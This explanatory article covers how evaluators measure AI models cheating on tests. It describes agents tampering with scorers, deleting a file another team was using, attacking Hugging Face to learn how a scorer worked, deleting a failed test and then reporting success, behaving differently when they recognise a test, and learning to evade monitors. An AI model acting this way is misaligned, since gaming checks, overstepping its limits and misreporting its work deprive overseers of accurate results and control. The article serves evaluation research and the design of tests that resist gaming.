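Several organisations now measure how often finished models cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

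Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. If a model always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest, a rate of 18.6% over 25 scenarios would have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. An error of that size is far too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but models with similar rates could easily rank differently on another set of scenarios.

These rates don't show which part of training caused the cheating. The models differ in their pretraining data, supervised examples, rewards and safety training, and the tracker tests released models, not the versions from just before reinforcement learning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often, so AISI suspects that training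 techniques matter more than capability. To test whether reinforcement learning is responsible, an evaluator would have to run the initial and fine-tuned models on the same scenarios.

The prompts and surroundings must also be the same, because they can change the cheating rate without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, it was 70% for agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had seen only an empty record.

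In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examined the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

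Cheating can also make a capability score impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
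| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures shows what the model completes within the rules, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly. Excluding cheats removed all the data for several long tasks. In a comparison before and after reinforcement learning, excluding them would also score the two models on different sets of tasks whenever one cheats more.

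### When the model recognises the test

A model that never exploits a checker can still give a misleading result if it behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined represent evaluation and ordinary use differently in at least some of their layers. A model that recognises a test sometimes also cheats on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and obtained the answers.

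More often, it is hard to predict how recognising a test will affect a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that reasoning models that say they are being tested mostly behave as before.

The best evidence comes from Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do, and compared each model's success rate in evaluations with its rate on comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so the tests made the models look less safe than they were.

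Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's true objective changed the success rate substantially, and telling them a false one changed it substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between evaluation and production was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes a similar finding from Google DeepMind, whose Gemini model took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle to solve.

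A small test of Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt the model into cheating, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also mentions what the benchmark measures, so the drop may have come from revealing the objective rather than from revealing that the task was a test. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

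### Measuring the effect of recognition

Adding a label is the easiest way to measure the effect, but can understate it. If a model has already identified a prompt as a likely test, the label changes little, and the model's behaviour with and without it may differ from its behaviour in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two more direct methods. Researchers can insert remarks about being tested into the model's written reasoning, or remove them, and see whether its actions change. They can also adjust the internal activations associated with recognising a test. Both methods have changed models' behaviour, though the effect of adjusting activations varied in size and direction between models. Adjusting activations requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have.

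Evaluators need to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test recognition to a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little idea of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to adjust the audit's other results.

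For a fine-tuned model, the evaluator needs to know whether training improved behaviour in real use or only in tests. Let c be the rate of cheating, with 0 for the initial model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. The improvement seen in tests is then

$$c_0^{\text{test}}-c_1^{\text{test}}=\big(c_0^{\text{use}}-c_1^{\text{use}}\big)+\big[(c_1^{\text{use}}-c_1^{\text{test}})-(c_0^{\text{use}}-c_0^{\text{test}})\big].$$

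The first term on the right is the real improvement. The term in square brackets is the change in how much better the model behaves in tests than in use. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Cheating in tests | Cheating in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 28% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned model | 5% | 25% |

The fine-tuned model improves by 23 points in tests, but only 5 of those points carry over to real use. The other 18 arise because the model behaves better in tests than in real use.

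Data from real use are valuable even when they are untidy. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. If an evaluator has no such data and the model clearly recognises the test, it may be best to give no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

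### Choosing by one held-out score

Developers use held-out scores to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep and which reward to use. Even picking the best-scoring saved version of one run selects partly for luck, and every further choice adds to this effect.

Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions and scores each with an independent standard error of 2 points, which is what a test of 625 problems gives at 50% accuracy. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. In general, the expected excess is

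$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i s_i\big]-\mu=\text{SE}\times m_n,$$

where s is a measured score, μ is the true score that all n versions share, and mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions compared | mₙ | Average excess of the best score, with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
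| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 2.97 | 5.9 points |

A developer who tries 20 combinations of reward and settings, and saves 20 versions of the model from each, has 400 versions to choose from. If the developer picks the one with the highest test score, that score probably overstates the model's ability, because it is partly luck. The initial model wasn't picked this way, so the whole overstatement looks like a gain from reinforcement learning. The overstatement is usually smaller than it would be with 400 independent versions, because versions from the same run get many of the same problems right and wrong.

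Choosing by score still helps when the versions really differ, just as choosing by a noisy proxy does.

The remedy is again a final test made up of problems the developer hasn't used to make any choices. It works only if the developer accepts the result. A developer who changes the reward after a disappointing score and reruns the final test has started selecting on that test too.

Developers can limit gaming of a final test by fixing in advance how many times they may use it and recording every use. It also helps if someone outside the training team holds the problems and reports only whether the gain exceeded an agreed margin, since an exact score gives developers more information for choosing between versions of the model. After the last permitted use, developers can use the problems for development, but they need a new set for the final test.

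New problems remove the effect of luck but not of a faulty grader, so the final test should also have a different grader from the one used to make the choices.

### How a public benchmark wears out

A public benchmark can lose its value in several ways at once. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and solutions must pass tests that the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

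At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of its models didn't solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details of a particular solution, such as a function name, that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features that the problem didn't ask for.

That comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could honestly solve any of them, the highest honest score would be about 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. Further gains would increasingly come from problems that a model could pass only by recalling or guessing what the tests required. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning recalled a detail that the tests required from the software's later release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could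 also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, a sign of contamination.

The audit didn't measure how much developers had worsened the problem by choosing model versions by their SWE-bench scores. But scores are so close to the ceiling that even a small selection bias could be as large as the remaining differences between models.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even a model that solved every sound task would need about 10 percentage points from broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete solutions can pass, so high scores can be as misleading as low ones.

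### Tests that are harder to game

Keeping the problems private is the simplest defence. Gray Swan does not publish its scenarios, and OpenAI recommends protecting public test sets with passwords and adding marker strings so that developers can filter the problems out of training data. Secrecy stops a model from learning the answers, but a model that has learned to exploit checkers in general can still do so. The evaluator should therefore also run the final check where the model can't reach or alter it.

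Another defence is to include tasks that no one can pass honestly. Any pass must then come from cheating or a fault in the test, so the evaluator doesn't need a judge to interpret it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants detectable exploits in ordinary coding tasks that can still be solved honestly, so a program can identify a model that uses one. AISI accidentally created an impossible task by misconfiguring an evaluation, and the model tried so persistently to reach the evaluation systems that it set off a security alert.

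Impossible tasks show what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed, so they probably overstate how often it cheats on normal work. They can also understate it if the model recognises them as tests. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments that peralice's team designed to tempt it, but it exploited the scoring of an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have flaws.

Reading transcripts can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the score. AISI reviews them by hand for its published capability evaluations, and uses a language model to flag suspicious runs when it studies cheating on a larger scale. When it asked the models about cheating, they did not reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Reviewers therefore have to compare a model's account with what it did. When a grader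 flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, peralice at first thought the flags were false alarms because the model's explanations sounded honest, but then found that the numbers it reported didn't match the ones in its code.

An automatic monitor will miss some cheating, and its error rate may change during training. If it flags a share s of cheating runs and a share f of honest ones, and the true cheating rate is c, the measured rate is

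$$\hat c = s\,c+f\,(1-c).$$

Suppose the monitor flags 80% of the initial model's cheating runs and 1% of its honest runs. If that model cheats in 5% of runs, the measured rate is 4.95%. If the fine-tuned model cheats in 10% of runs but the monitor flags only 40% of them, and still flags 1% of honest runs, the measured rate is 4.9%, and the evaluator would report no change. As with an automatic judge, people should therefore check a random sample of runs from each model, including unflagged ones.

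The 2025 testbed gives a reason to expect such a change. A language model that flagged hacked solutions was right 67% of the time on a prepared set of examples, but only about 50% during training. Its verdicts were part of the training, and in some runs the model being trained learned to exploit the monitors' faults. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour. But METR similarly warned that if a later model showed far less visible misbehaviour, this could mean that the model had learned to evade detection.

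A second grader is most useful if it works differently from the one used in training. If the model writes a program, the second grader might be a secure set of tests, as in EleutherAI's testbed, or an engineer who reads the code without seeing the score. It must also stay out of training. If developers penalise the model for every cheat this grader finds, the number of detected cheats may fall only because the model has learned which cheats the grader misses.
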